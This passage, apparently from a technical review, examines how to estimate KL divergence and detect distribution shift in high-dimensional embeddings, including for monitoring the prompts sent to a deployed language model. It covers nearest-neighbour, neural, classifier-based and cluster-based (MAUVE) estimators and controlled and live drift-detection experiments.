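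### Up to fifty dimensions

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated their estimators of the Rényi integral in one and two dimensions. In two dimensions, the plug-in estimator's error fell roughly as $n^{-0.1}$ for smoothness 2 and $n^{-0.2}$ for smoothness 4, slower than the theoretical $n^{-0.33}$ and $n^{-0.4}$. The first-order estimator's error fell as $n^{-0.65}$ and $n^{-0.6}$, so halving the error took about three times the data. No estimator's error can fall faster than $n^{-1/2}$ in the long run, so the samples were evidently too small for the theoretical rates to apply, even in two dimensions.

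Zhao and Lai tested the nearest-neighbour estimator of KL divergence on two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate. The true values are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 nats in one, two and three dimensions. With three neighbours and at least 10,000 repetitions per sample size, the bias fell as $n^{-0.68}$, $n^{-0.47}$ and $n^{-0.36}$, so halving it took about 2.8, 4.4 and 6.9 times the data. The variance fell as $n^{-0.94}$, $n^{-0.85}$ and $n^{-0.81}$, which is slower than $1/n$. Their variance theorem doesn't cover this pair because it assumes that p/q is bounded, and shifting the mean of a normal distribution makes p/q unbounded.

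Çadırcı and Singull looked at a case where the true divergence is zero. They estimated the KL divergence between normal data and a normal distribution fitted to the same data, using the nearest neighbour of each point. With 100 points, 5% of the estimates exceeded 0.126 nats in two dimensions and 0.149 in three. With 1,000 points, these cut-offs fell to 0.036 and 0.044. (The paper also lists fitted slopes for the average estimate. They are all slightly positive, which contradicts its statement that the average approaches zero.)

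In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used higher dimensions (4, 10, 25 and 50) and between 100 and 50,000 points. The means again differed by 1 in every coordinate, so the true KL divergence was about 2, 5, 12.5 and 25 nats. Their task was easier than the team's because the estimator was given one of the two densities. In four dimensions, a version that uses $\sqrt n$ neighbours was reliable with 5,000 or more points. All versions became less stable as the dimension rose.

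For an application in 25 dimensions, Li and colleagues estimated the divergence of each coordinate separately and summed the estimates. The sum is correct if the coordinates are independent. In their normal test case, neighbouring coordinates had a correlation of only 0.06, so the sum would miss about 0.05 of 12.5 nats. But if all 25 coordinates were near-copies, the sum would count the same shift 25 times.

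### Nearest neighbours on images and network outputs

Aksoy and colleagues built a dataset of d-by-d black-and-white images with a known KL divergence. Images in one class have a white row at a random position, and images in the other have a white column. Each pixel then flips with probability 0.1. If $a_r$ is the number of white pixels in row r and $b_c$ the number in column c, the log ratio of the two probabilities of an image is

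$$\ln\sum_r 81^{a_r}-\ln\sum_c 81^{b_c}.$$

Averaging this over images with a white row gives the KL divergence. For d = 8 it is 26.6 bits, or 18.4 nats.

The nearest-neighbour estimate was reliable for d × d images with d between about 6 and 15 (36 to 225 pixels). For larger images it was too low, and the error grew with d. For very small images it is probably far too high, because so few different images exist that many distances are tied.

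Estimates in 225 dimensions are much more reliable than the worst-case rates would suggest. However, the true divergence at d = 15 is nearly 40 nats, so an error of two nats would be only about 5%. The same error would be four times the true divergence of 0.5 nats in the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, where the means are one unit apart.

With 1,000 points in each sample, a rough calculation suggests that the estimator would average about half the true value on that example. The squared distance averages 8,192 between two reference points and 8,193 between a reference point and a deployment point, while the nearest neighbours have squared distances of about 7,700. The average log ratio of the two neighbour distances is therefore about 1/15,400, and multiplying by the dimension, 4,096, gives 0.27 nats. The estimate would also vary by a few nats from one pair of samples to the next, so it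 would often be negative.

To choose the number of neighbours k, Aksoy and colleagues randomly split one sample into two halves and estimate the divergence between them. The true value is zero, so any other average is bias. They repeat this over several splits and keep the k whose average is closest to zero. They claim no guarantee for the method, and it can't detect a bias that appears only when the distributions differ. When both halves come from the same distribution, a point's distance to its k-th neighbour in the other half behaves almost exactly like the distance to its k-th neighbour in its own half, so the estimate averages almost zero for every k, in any number of dimensions. The procedure therefore mostly picks a k with little noise. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the estimator would pass this check and still give half the true divergence.

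Aksoy and colleagues also applied the estimator to the outputs of trained classifiers, comparing each class with all the others. A classifier with K classes computes K scores, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change its answer, so they subtracted the last score from the rest. This leaves K − 1 numbers, one for the binary images and nine for handwritten digits, and the estimator works best in such low dimensions. For the binary images, the estimate was 7.5 bits for a fully connected network's outputs and 26.6 bits for the inputs. A lower value for the outputs is consistent with the data-processing inequality, but the true divergence between the outputs is unknown. The result is therefore little evidence of how the estimator would do on a hidden layer with 4,096 numbers.

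### Stable estimates of an infinite divergence

Aksoy and colleagues add tiny noise to their data, which may leave the estimates unchanged only because the estimates reflect the gaps between sample points. We can test this explanation with two parallel line segments.

Put P on a segment of length 1 and Q on a parallel segment 0.01 away, with points spread uniformly along each. After adding noise with standard deviation σ, the true KL divergence is $0.01^2/2\sigma^2$. With 1,000 points in each sample and one neighbour, a reference point's nearest neighbour on its own segment is about 0.0005 away, while the other segment is 0.01 away. When the noise is much smaller than these gaps, the estimate depends only on the gaps:

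| Noise σ | True KL (nats) | Estimate, 1,000 points | Estimate, 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 500,000 | about 7 | not yet stable |
| 0.000001 | 50 million | about 7 | about 16 |
| 0.0000001 | 5 billion | about 7 | about 16 |

The estimate is stable but wrong by a factor of up to several hundred million. A hundred times as much data raises it by 2 ln 100, or 9.2 nats, because the gaps along each segment become a hundred times smaller. This suggests that increasing the sample size while keeping the noise tiny is a better check than varying the noise. If the estimate keeps rising, it is probably measuring the gaps.

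The true KL divergence is finite for some of Aksoy and colleagues' datasets but not all. In the binary images, random flips can turn any image into any other, so the divergence is finite. The Yin-Yang dataset consists of points in a disc, and each point's class depends only on its region. The classes don't overlap, so the true divergence between their inputs is infinite, but Aksoy and colleagues report 6.3 bits.

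### Neural estimators and a bound from below

Neural estimators such as MINE train a network f to maximise a lower bound on the divergence. A bound similar to MINE's comes from a simple inequality. For any positive number r, the expression rf − e^f is largest when f = ln r, where it equals r ln r − r. Setting r = p(x)/q(x) and averaging over Q gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P f(x)-\mathbb{E}_Q\,e^{f(x)}+1 ,$$

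with equality when f is the log density ratio. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan proved a convergence rate for an estimator of this family. It holds if the density ratio belongs to a class of functions defined by a kernel, an assumption that is hard to compare with bounded derivatives.

The bound is too low when the network can't represent the log ratio. The estimate can also be far too high if the network overfits its training points and is then evaluated on those same points. Using held-out data for evaluation removes this upward bias because, for a fixed f, the right-hand side is on average a lower bound on the divergence.

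Held-out data don't make the bound tight, though. In the 4,096-dimensional example, suppose we estimate the two means from half the data. Let f be the log density ratio of two normal distributions with these means and variance 1. On held-out points from P, f averages about 0.5, the true KL divergence. But the noise in the estimated means makes f vary widely, and the average of e^f under Q is about 3,600. The lower bound is therefore about −3,600 nats, which is valid but useless. Multiplying f by the best constant, about 0.06, raises the bound to only 0.03 nats, 6% of the true value.

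The exponential term also causes error when f is perfect. For normal distributions that differ only in their means, the variance of e^f under Q is $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}-1$. With 1,000 points, the standard error of the average of e^f is 0.04 at a divergence of 0.5 nats and about 700 at 10 nats. The ln N limit described earlier has the same cause.

### Why classifiers fail on distant distributions

A domain classifier can also estimate KL divergence. If the two samples have the same size and the classifier is ideal, its log odds that a point came from P are equal to ln(p/q). Averaging these log odds over points from P gives the divergence.

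Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that estimating a density ratio with a classifier typically works when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and often fails badly above that. They call this failure the density-chasm problem. If the distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate the samples almost perfectly even when its estimate of the ratio is poor, so further training does little to improve the estimate.

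Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in one dimension with 10,000 samples, a normal distribution p with standard deviation 0.000001 and a normal distribution q with standard deviation 1. If both are centred at zero, the KL divergence is 13.3 nats. The classifier had one parameter and the correct form, and a grid search ruled out optimisation failure. The fitted parameter was still far from the right value, because the nearest of 10,000 points from q is typically about 0.0001 from zero, or 100 standard deviations of p. The classifier could place its boundary almost anywhere in that gap without misclassifying a sample. Over the range tested, exponentially larger samples reduced the error only linearly.

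*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses two normal distributions with variance 1 and means m and −m. The true log ratio is 2mx, but if a threshold separates the two samples perfectly, a steeper slope always fits better, so the fitted slope and the estimated divergence grow without limit unless training stops early. With 1,000 points in each sample, the samples typically become separable at m ≈ 3.2, where the KL divergence is about 21 nats, close to the rule of thumb of 20 nats. The paper also shows noticeably inaccurate log ratios for a pair of two-dimensional distributions with a divergence of only 9 nats.

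A linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can separate 2,000 points perfectly for practically any assignment of labels, so it can separate the team's two samples of 1,000 even if the distribution hasn't changed. Accuracy on held-out points would still be a valid basis for a test, but a divergence computed from the classifier's log odds would depend mainly on how the team limited its training.

*Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) used a classifier's log ratio to move one normal distribution towards another. The true KL divergence fell in 1 and 10 dimensions, but in 100 and 1,000 dimensions a classifier with 100 million parameters gave no useful guidance and training diverged. The experiment tested the ratio as a training signal, so it is only indirect evidence about estimates of the divergence between two fixed distributions.

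### Crossing the gap in small steps

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to build intermediate datasets, or waymarks, that lead gradually from P to Q. One method pairs each point $x_0$ from P with a point $x_m$ from Q and computes

$$x_k=\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;x_0+\alpha_k x_m ,$$

with $\alpha_k$ rising from 0 to 1. A classifier estimates the density ratio between each pair of neighbouring datasets. The product of these ratios is p/q, since the intermediate densities cancel. With the same 10,000 samples, this almost exactly recovered the right parameter in the one-dimensional example. Rhodes and colleagues also report accurate estimates of mutual information above 30 nats in high-dimensional problems.

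Each classifier is trained only on its own two neighbouring datasets, but the final estimate evaluates all of them at the same points, so the classifiers themselves face a distribution shift. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch and found no harm from it in their experiments. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) found that it does matter for the normal distributions N(−1, 0.1) and N(1, 0.2) with three waymarks. (The KL divergence is about 10 nats if 0.1 and 0.2 are variances, and about 50 if they are standard deviations.) All four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions, but they and their product were inaccurate on points from P and Q.

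Srivastava and colleagues instead train a single classifier to distinguish P, Q and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. For this pair they used a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails cover the gap. The difference between the classifier's scores for P and Q estimates the log ratio wherever any of the distributions has data. This estimate was much closer to the truth than an ordinary classifier's.

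*Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) replaces the waymarks with a continuous path from P to Q. Its benchmark has up to 320 coordinates in pairs with a correlation of 0.8, and the task is to estimate the mutual information between the two halves of the pairs. This equals the KL divergence from a distribution with the same coordinates but no correlation. Each pair contributes 0.51 nats:

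| Dimension | True value (nats) | Single classifier | Path-based estimate | Sample size N at which ln N equals the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.2 | avoids complete failure | matches the truth | 27,000 |
| 80 | 20.4 | fails completely | matches the truth | 750 million |
| 160 | 40.9 | fails completely | matches the truth | about 6 × 10^17 |
| 320 | 81.7 | fails completely | matches the truth | about 3 × 10^35 |

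*Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) repeats the benchmark with newer path-based methods. All of them were accurate after enough training steps.

The ln N limit applies to lower bounds that must hold for every distribution, so these successes don't contradict it. The benchmark is very regular, with identical pairs, a simple quadratic log ratio and an equally regular path between the distributions. Simulations can also supply as much training data as the method needs, while the team has 1,000 prompts. These methods solve the problem of distributions that are too far apart. The team may instead need to detect a shift of half a nat among 4,096 noisy coordinates, and more waymarks wouldn't help with that.

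### MAUVE: comparing clusters instead of densities

MAUVE, the measure that Seegmiller and Preum applied to user prompts, avoids estimating densities in the full space. It has four steps:

1. A language model converts each text into a vector, and principal component analysis usually shortens the vectors.
2. The k-means algorithm pools the vectors from both samples and divides them into k clusters, assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre.
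3. Counting the share of each sample in each cluster gives two histograms, p̂ and q̂.
4. For every weight λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE forms the mixture $r_\lambda=\lambda\hat p+(1-\lambda)\hat q$. It then calculates $e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\|r_\lambda)}$ and $e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\|r_\lambda)}$, usually with c = 5. These pairs of numbers trace a curve, and the score is the area under it.

The MAUVE score is 1 for identical histograms and close to 0 for histograms that don't overlap, so a high score means a small shift. The mixtures keep the KL divergences finite for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

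Sampling error makes two samples from the same distribution look different. Suppose P = Q, each sample has n points and every cluster has plenty of them. The KL divergence from p̂ to the even mixture then averages about

$$\frac{k-1}{4n} .$$

With 100 clusters and 1,000 points in each sample, this is 0.025 nats, and MAUVE is about 0.97 instead of 1. With 500 clusters of equal size, a typical cluster contains only two points from each sample, so the formula is no longer accurate, and a direct calculation gives 0.15 nats. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the true KL divergence from P to the even mixture is only 0.11 nats. With 500 clusters, two samples with no shift would therefore give a higher estimate than the true value for this real shift.

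The team can still use the score as a test statistic. K-means doesn't use the labels that mark which sample each vector came from, so shuffling them doesn't change the clusters. The permutation test is therefore valid without splitting the data or clustering again, if the prompts are independent.

The formula for the sampling error doesn't include the dimension of the vectors, so with 100 clusters the error is the same in 10 dimensions as in 4,096. But the method estimates the divergence between the histograms, which can be much smaller than the divergence between P and Q.

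The amount of divergence lost depends on where the cluster boundaries lie. In the 4,096-dimensional example, two clusters with a boundary halfway between the means, at right angles to the shift, preserve 0.31 nats of the original 0.5. Four clusters along the same direction can preserve 0.43 nats. But if the boundary between two clusters is randomly oriented, the divergence between the histograms is typically about 0.00008 nats. The team could estimate this divergence to within about 0.001 nats but would learn almost nothing about the shift.

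Adding clusters reduces this loss only if some of the new boundaries cut across the shift, and it always adds sampling error. K-means chooses clusters to minimize the distances within them, so its boundaries tend to divide the data along the directions with the most variance. If topic dominates the embeddings, MAUVE will be sensitive to a change in the mix of topics but may miss a change from polite to hostile prompts within each topic.

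The quantity being estimated also changes whenever the clusters change. If the team reruns k-means each month on the pooled reference and deployment prompts, a lower score in June than in May may partly reflect different cluster boundaries. Fitting the clusters once, on separate reference data, would avoid this, but new kinds of prompts would then be assigned to the nearest old cluster.

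## Controlled experiments: detecting shifts that were put in on purpose

In a controlled experiment on shift detection, researchers alter a chosen share of a dataset in a chosen way and measure how often a method raises an alarm. The alarm rate on altered data is the method's power, and the rate on unaltered data is its false-alarm rate. Unlike most simulations, these experiments use real images, text and speech, so the true divergence is usually unknown. They can therefore show whether a method detects a shift, but rarely whether its divergence estimate is correct.

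### An early comparison on images

Rabanser and colleagues compared many detection methods on two image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each. They altered the test images in ten ways:

- random noise on the pixels, at three strengths
- combinations of rotation, sideways movement and zoom, at three strengths
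- adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier
- removal of images from one class
- medium rotation, movement and zoom, combined with removing images from one class
- the same medium changes, applied to test data from one class only

For each kind of shift, they varied the share of images affected, from 10% to 100%.

They then reduced each image to 32 numbers in four ways: principal component analysis, a random projection, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) with either trained or random weights. Another method reduced each image to the ten class scores of a classifier trained on reference data. They also tested the raw pixels.

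Each of these representations went through two tests with a 5% false-alarm rate. One was the MMD permutation test with the median heuristic. The other applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to each coordinate separately, with a Bonferroni correction. The experiments also included the domain-classifier test described earlier, which uses half the data for training.

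The table shows the percentage of runs that raised an alarm for each number of deployment images, averaged over all ten shifts. Results for the MMD test stop at 1,000 images because the computation it needs grows quickly with sample size.

| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores, single-coordinate tests | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Raw pixels, single-coordinate tests | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
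| 32 principal components, single-coordinate tests | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Random-weight autoencoder, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The domain classifier did badly on samples of up to 100 images, which gave it at most 50 deployment images to learn from, but it largely caught up on larger samples.

The number of coordinates had only a limited effect on detection. With 1,000 images, the single-coordinate tests detected 54% to 56% of shifts on raw pixels and on all four 32-number reductions, although a CIFAR-10 image has 96 times as many raw pixel values. Only the class scores did clearly better, at 70%. They may have helped because they keep the directions that the classifier learned to use to separate classes, and a test has more power when it measures along the directions in which the data shifted.

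The averages hide large differences between shifts. With class scores and 10,000 images, the tests detected the strongest noise every time and the weakest noise in only 10% of runs. Each figure comes from about 30 runs, so 10% is three alarms. Even without a shift, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise three or more alarms in 30 runs about a fifth of the time. The weak noise was probably detectable in the images themselves, but the class scores hid it. The background of an MNIST image is exactly black, so even faint noise should show up in individual pixels.

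Small shifts in general needed far more data. With class scores, the detection rate for large shifts was already 54% at 20 images, while small shifts needed 10,000 images to reach the same rate. Shifts that affected only 10% of the images were detectable in 54% of runs at 1,000 images and 66% at 10,000. When every image changed, the rates were 84% and 86%. (Rabanser and colleagues describe rates above 50% as better than chance, but for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, chance is 5%.)

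### Shifts that were harmless or unplanned

One experiment used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The reference sample had views from 0 to 175 degrees, and the deployment sample had views from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected this shift and raised no alarm when the angles were mixed at random. The shift was harmless, however, because it did not reduce the object classifier's accuracy.

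Rabanser and colleagues' tests also detected a shift that nobody had injected, between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which most users treat as samples from one distribution. The domain classifier's most confident examples included many sixes, and the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers chose the sixes after looking at the data, but correcting for ten possible digits would not change the conclusion.

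This difference also appeared harmless. It may arise because each writer contributed many digits and the two parts of MNIST have different writers. If so, this is the dependence problem described earlier, with writers in place of users.

### A subtle difference between two test sets

CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set as closely as possible. Classifiers often score lower on it, which suggests some difference remains. Santoro and Panaretos tried to detect this difference with their kernel likelihood-ratio test, using 32-by-32 colour images (3,072 numbers each) and 75 pairs of samples at each sample size.

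| Images per sample | Likelihood-ratio test | Spectrally regularised MMD | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21% | 17% | 7% |
| 500 | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| 750 | 61% | 51% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 78% | 29% |

When both samples came from CIFAR-10, all three tests raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of runs, close to the intended rate, so the choice of test made a large difference to power at the same dimension and sample size. Most of the gain over MMDAgg came with spectral regularisation. The likelihood-ratio test's further lead of four points at 1,000 images is within the sampling error of 75 runs. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so the larger samples overlapped heavily and the 75 runs give less information than 75 independent samples would.

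Santoro and Panaretos also injected known shifts into simulated data with up to 1,500 dimensions and 100 points per sample. One shift moved the mean by 1 in two coordinates, another tripled the variance in five, and a third added 2% to the radius of a sphere on whose surface the points lay.

| Dimension | Mean, likelihood ratio | Mean, MMDAgg | Variance, likelihood ratio | Variance, MMDAgg | Radius, likelihood ratio |
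|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 9% |
| 500 | 77% | 72% | 99% | 45% | 34% |
| 1,500 | 34% | 35% | 83% | 17% | 91% |

The KL divergence from the original to the shifted distribution is 1 nat for the mean shift and about 1.1 nats for the variance shift, in every dimension. Yet at 1,500 dimensions the likelihood-ratio test detected the variance shift more than twice as often as the mean shift, while MMDAgg detected it half as often. KL divergence alone therefore doesn't determine how detectable a shift is. The KL divergence between the spheres is infinite because they don't overlap, but the test rarely detected the difference in 50 dimensions. Power rose with dimension because distances between random points on a sphere vary less in high dimensions, which makes a 2% change easier to detect.

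For the mean shift, the power formula from Ramdas and colleagues gives a detection rate of 94% at 500 dimensions and 57% at 1,500. The measured rates were lower, which is unsurprising because both tests divide their 5% false-alarm rate among several kernel bandwidths. The formula is useful here because it describes this kind of shift rather than the worst one in a large class.

### DriftLens: new classes in text and images

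Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, tested DriftLens, a monitoring method for the embeddings inside a trained classifier. The embeddings had 768 numbers for most models and 4,608 for VGG16, an older image network. DriftLens reduces them to 150 principal components (25 in the speech experiment). It then fits one normal distribution to the reference sample and another to the current window of deployment data, and computes

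$$\|\mu_b-\mu_w\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_b+\Sigma_w-2(\Sigma_b\Sigma_w)^{1/2}\big),$$

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the reference sample (b) and the window (w). This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two normal distributions.

A covariance matrix for 150 coordinates has 11,325 separate entries, so an estimate from 500 points is noisy and biases the distance upwards. DriftLens accounts for this much like a permutation test does. It computes the distance for 10,000 random windows of held-out data without drift, each the same size as the deployment window, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of these distances exceed it.

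In most of the experiments, drift meant a class that the classifier had never seen. For example, one classifier learned to sort news articles into world, business and sport, and the drifted windows contained 5% to 20% science and technology articles. With the language model BERT, DriftLens detected a 5% share of these articles in 83% of 500-article windows and 98% of 1,000-article windows. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1%. The MMD test never detected the 5% share at either size, and it detected a 10% share in 15% of the smaller windows and 73% of the larger ones.

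However, part of this gap may come from calibration rather than from a better distance measure. The MMD test was set to a 5% false-alarm rate, which should give about 25 false alarms in roughly 500 undrifted windows, but it raised none. Its permutation threshold was probably too high, because Greco and colleagues had balanced the reference samples and undrifted windows by class, which made them vary less than independent draws would. DriftLens also used all 59,480 training articles as its reference, while the MMD test used 5,000.

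DriftLens did better than the other methods in 11 of 13 cases. In the journal version, which has the same title, Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025) report 15 of 17. However, in a test with a vision transformer trained to classify landscapes and buildings, where 10% of the pictures in each window of 1,000 showed the sea, DriftLens detected the shift in 50% of windows, compared with 97% for MMD.

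They also tested whether the distance increases with the amount of drift. When the drifted share rose from 20% by one percentage point per window, the rank correlation between share and distance was 0.99. This is good evidence that the distance correctly ranked different amounts of the same shift, but it doesn't show that equal distances mean equally large shifts across different kinds of new material. When drift came and went at a constant 40%, the rank correlation was 0.85, about the highest value possible for such an on-off pattern. This shows only that drifted windows scored higher than undrifted ones.

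### Alarms when nothing has changed

The speech experiment used a classifier that identifies a speaker's gender, with new accents as the drift. The four competing methods raised false alarms in 85% to 95% of undrifted windows of 500 recordings and in all undrifted windows of 1,000. DriftLens raised false alarms in 3%, 7% and 16% of windows of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 recordings. When 20% of the recordings had new accents, it detected the drift in 42%, 85% and 99% of windows of those sizes.

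The false-alarm rate of a valid test doesn't rise with the sample size, so these alarms probably reflect a real difference. The likely source is the reference sample, which Greco and colleagues drew from the classifier's training data for the competing methods. A network often fits its training data more closely than new data, so the embeddings can differ even if the inputs come from the same distribution. DriftLens set its threshold with data from outside the training set, which would remove much of this problem. Many of the competing methods also raised frequent false alarms on a small newsgroup dataset, but hardly any on the much larger news dataset. That fits the explanation, since networks tend to overfit small datasets more.

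A team that monitors a language model should therefore take its reference prompts from data that the model has not trained on. Otherwise, an alarm may only mean that the model has not trained on the deployment prompts.

The Cramér–von Mises test, a competing method that compares cumulative distributions one coordinate at a time, also failed, but for a different reason. On VGG16's embeddings, it raised an alarm on every undrifted window, while MMD did so on at most 2% of them and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on none. A real difference between the samples would be unlikely to produce such different results, so the fault probably lies in how the Cramér–von Mises test handled these vectors.

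### Aerial photographs in very small windows

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, used much smaller samples, with windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs, then fed them photographs of matching classes from two other collections. They tested whether three open-source toolkits could detect the change from the vectors just before the classification layer. These vectors have 512 numbers in the smallest network, ResNet18.

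With ResNet18, the Cramér–von Mises test from the toolkit Alibi-Detect had a consistently high detection rate, even with windows of 16 images. A test based on Hellinger distance, from another toolkit, needed larger windows. But the study defines detection rate as the share of shifted windows that trigger an alarm, so a test that always raises an alarm would score 100%. When Greco and colleagues used Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, it raised an alarm on every undrifted window, so a high detection rate for this test means little without a false-alarm rate measured under the same conditions.

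Detection from 16 images is still plausible because the shift was large, lowering ResNet18's accuracy from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections. Almansour and Tonguz also scored images one at a time, for instance by the classifier's highest raw class score. Given one shifted and one ordinary image, this score ranked them correctly 73% of the time. If the scores for shifted and ordinary images are normally distributed with equal variance, their means are about 0.85 standard deviations apart. The average of 16 scores would then detect the shift with a power of about 96%, provided that all 16 images have shifted and the reference sample is large.

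### Road tests: using accuracy as a measure of size

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, studied recordings of other vehicles cutting in front of a self-driving car. They used a network to turn each 10-to-15-second recording into 64 numbers, then tested whether a domain classifier could tell two sets of recordings apart. The driving software was the same in both sets.

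The classifier was right 53.3% of the time when comparing two weeks in one region, and 66.5% when comparing two regions in the same week. By the bound given earlier, the total variation distance is at least about 0.07 between weeks and 0.33 between regions, ignoring sampling error. These estimates are more informative than two p-values would be. In a separate comparison, the length of the representation again made little difference, with accuracy between about 54% and 56% for vectors of 10, 64 and 128 numbers.

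To detect a true classifier accuracy of 66.5% with 80% power, a test needs about 60 held-out recordings. To detect 53.3%, it needs about 1,400. Both counts exclude the recordings used to train the classifier.

Lu and colleagues checked the method on one-dimensional synthetic data with 20,000 points per distribution. Without a shift, the classifier's accuracy was 49.9%, close to the expected 50%, but a single run can't establish a false-alarm rate. In another case, 10% of the deployment data came from a narrow spike. The true total variation distance is just under 0.1, so the best possible accuracy is just under 55%. The classifier reached 53.1%, which gives a lower bound of 0.06, so the bound missed about a third of the distance even in this easy setting.

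The real recordings are segments of longer drives, which creates a further problem. If segments of one drive end up in both the training and the held-out data, the classifier can learn to recognise the drive, and its accuracy will exceed 50% even if the two weeks have the same distribution. Assigning all segments of a drive to either the training or the held-out data would prevent this. Training the classifier to distinguish two random sets of drives from the same week would then show what accuracy to expect without a shift.

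### Why success here doesn't contradict the worst-case theory

Starting from 768 dimensions, DriftLens detected small shares of new articles with 500 or 1,000 points. The chi-squared test described earlier would need about 2^388 points in that many dimensions (for smoothness 2), but that figure is for the worst-case ripples. A batch of science articles produces a coarse shift, probably largely along directions that a news classifier already uses.

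A rough calculation shows that such a shift can be easy to detect. Suppose the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the reference sample is very large, and 5% of a window of 1,000 points comes from a new class. The window's mean then moves by 5% of the distance between the means of the new class and the old data. The squared-distance test reaches 80% power if that distance is about 4.2 in 150 dimensions, 6.2 in 768 and 9.8 in 4,608. Distances of this size are plausible between classes in a trained classifier.

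Rabanser and colleagues' results also fit the theory for shifts of a fixed shape. Altering 10% of the images instead of all makes the shift ten times smaller, so the theory predicts that the same power takes about 100 times as much data. With class scores, the tests detected 61% of shifts at 50 images when all the images were altered. When only 10% were altered, they detected 54% at 1,000 images and 66% at 10,000. Matching the 61% rate therefore took between 20 and 200 times as much data.

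The main weakness of these experiments is that the experimenter chooses the shift. New classes, rotated images and images from other datasets are easy to create and name, and most of these shifts are large. Many of the detectors also used features from classifiers that had learned to separate similar classes. A detection rate from such an experiment is valid for the shift, strength and representation tested, but it provides little evidence about detecting changes that nobody thought to inject.

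A team can still use the method on its own system. It could mix prompts in a new language, or from a new profession, into windows of 1,000 held-out prompts so that they make up 5% of each window, then count the alarms. It should also run the same number of windows with nothing mixed in, to measure the false-alarm rate.

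## Live monitoring: thresholds, repeated checks and false alarms

A deployed monitor repeats the same comparison for as long as the model is in use. A frozen encoder turns a fixed reference sample and a window of recent deployment data into vectors, and the monitor raises an alarm if the divergence score between them exceeds a threshold. Only the window changes between checks, for instance by sliding forward a day at a time. A team therefore can't infer from the false-alarm rate on single windows how many false alarms to expect over several months.

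### A monitor in commercial use

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor on Fiddler AI's commercial platform. Four of the five authors worked at Fiddler, so this is the vendor's own account. Like MAUVE, the monitor compares what share of each of the two samples falls in each k-means cluster, but it fits the clusters only once, on the reference vectors. Its score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each sample's shares to the even mixture of the two.

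The paper draws on 18 months of deployment but gives details of only one case, the search queries on an online design platform. The reference sample had 500,000 queries, each encoded as 384 numbers. The monitor processed 1.3 million queries over two and a half months and produced one score per day. In the fifth week the score rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. That same week, the customer had changed how its data pipeline handled such queries.

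The monitor thus found a real change, and the cluster shares helped locate its cause. But Gupta and colleagues report no threshold, false-alarm rate or count of missed changes, so this one success is only weak evidence of the monitor's reliability. In their experiments on three text datasets, the score's sensitivity stopped improving beyond about 6 to 10 clusters and 256 vector entries. They measured sensitivity by how much the score rose, not by how often it would detect a shift at a given false-alarm rate.

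### What other tools compute

DataEval's *Divergence*, another page from the software library's documentation, recommends HP (Henze–Penrose) divergence for measuring the size of a shift. For samples of equal size it is

$$\frac12\int\frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)}\,dx ,$$

which runs from 0 for equal distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. One estimator links all the points from both samples into the shortest possible tree and counts the links between a reference point and a deployment point. The other counts how many of each point's nearest neighbours come from its own sample. Neither gives a p-value, and DataEval states that there is "no principled threshold" for the score. It advises comparing the score with an earlier baseline, an expected value or a trend.

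DataEval also warns that the nearest-neighbour version can overestimate the divergence when points are sparse for the dimension. The estimate can also be far too low. In the earlier example, with 1,000 points per sample and means one unit apart in 4,096 dimensions, the true HP divergence is about 0.20. By a rough calculation, only about 50.5% of nearest neighbours come from the same sample, which gives an estimate of about 0.01. DataEval's advice that a score near 0 confirms good coverage by the training data would be wrong here.

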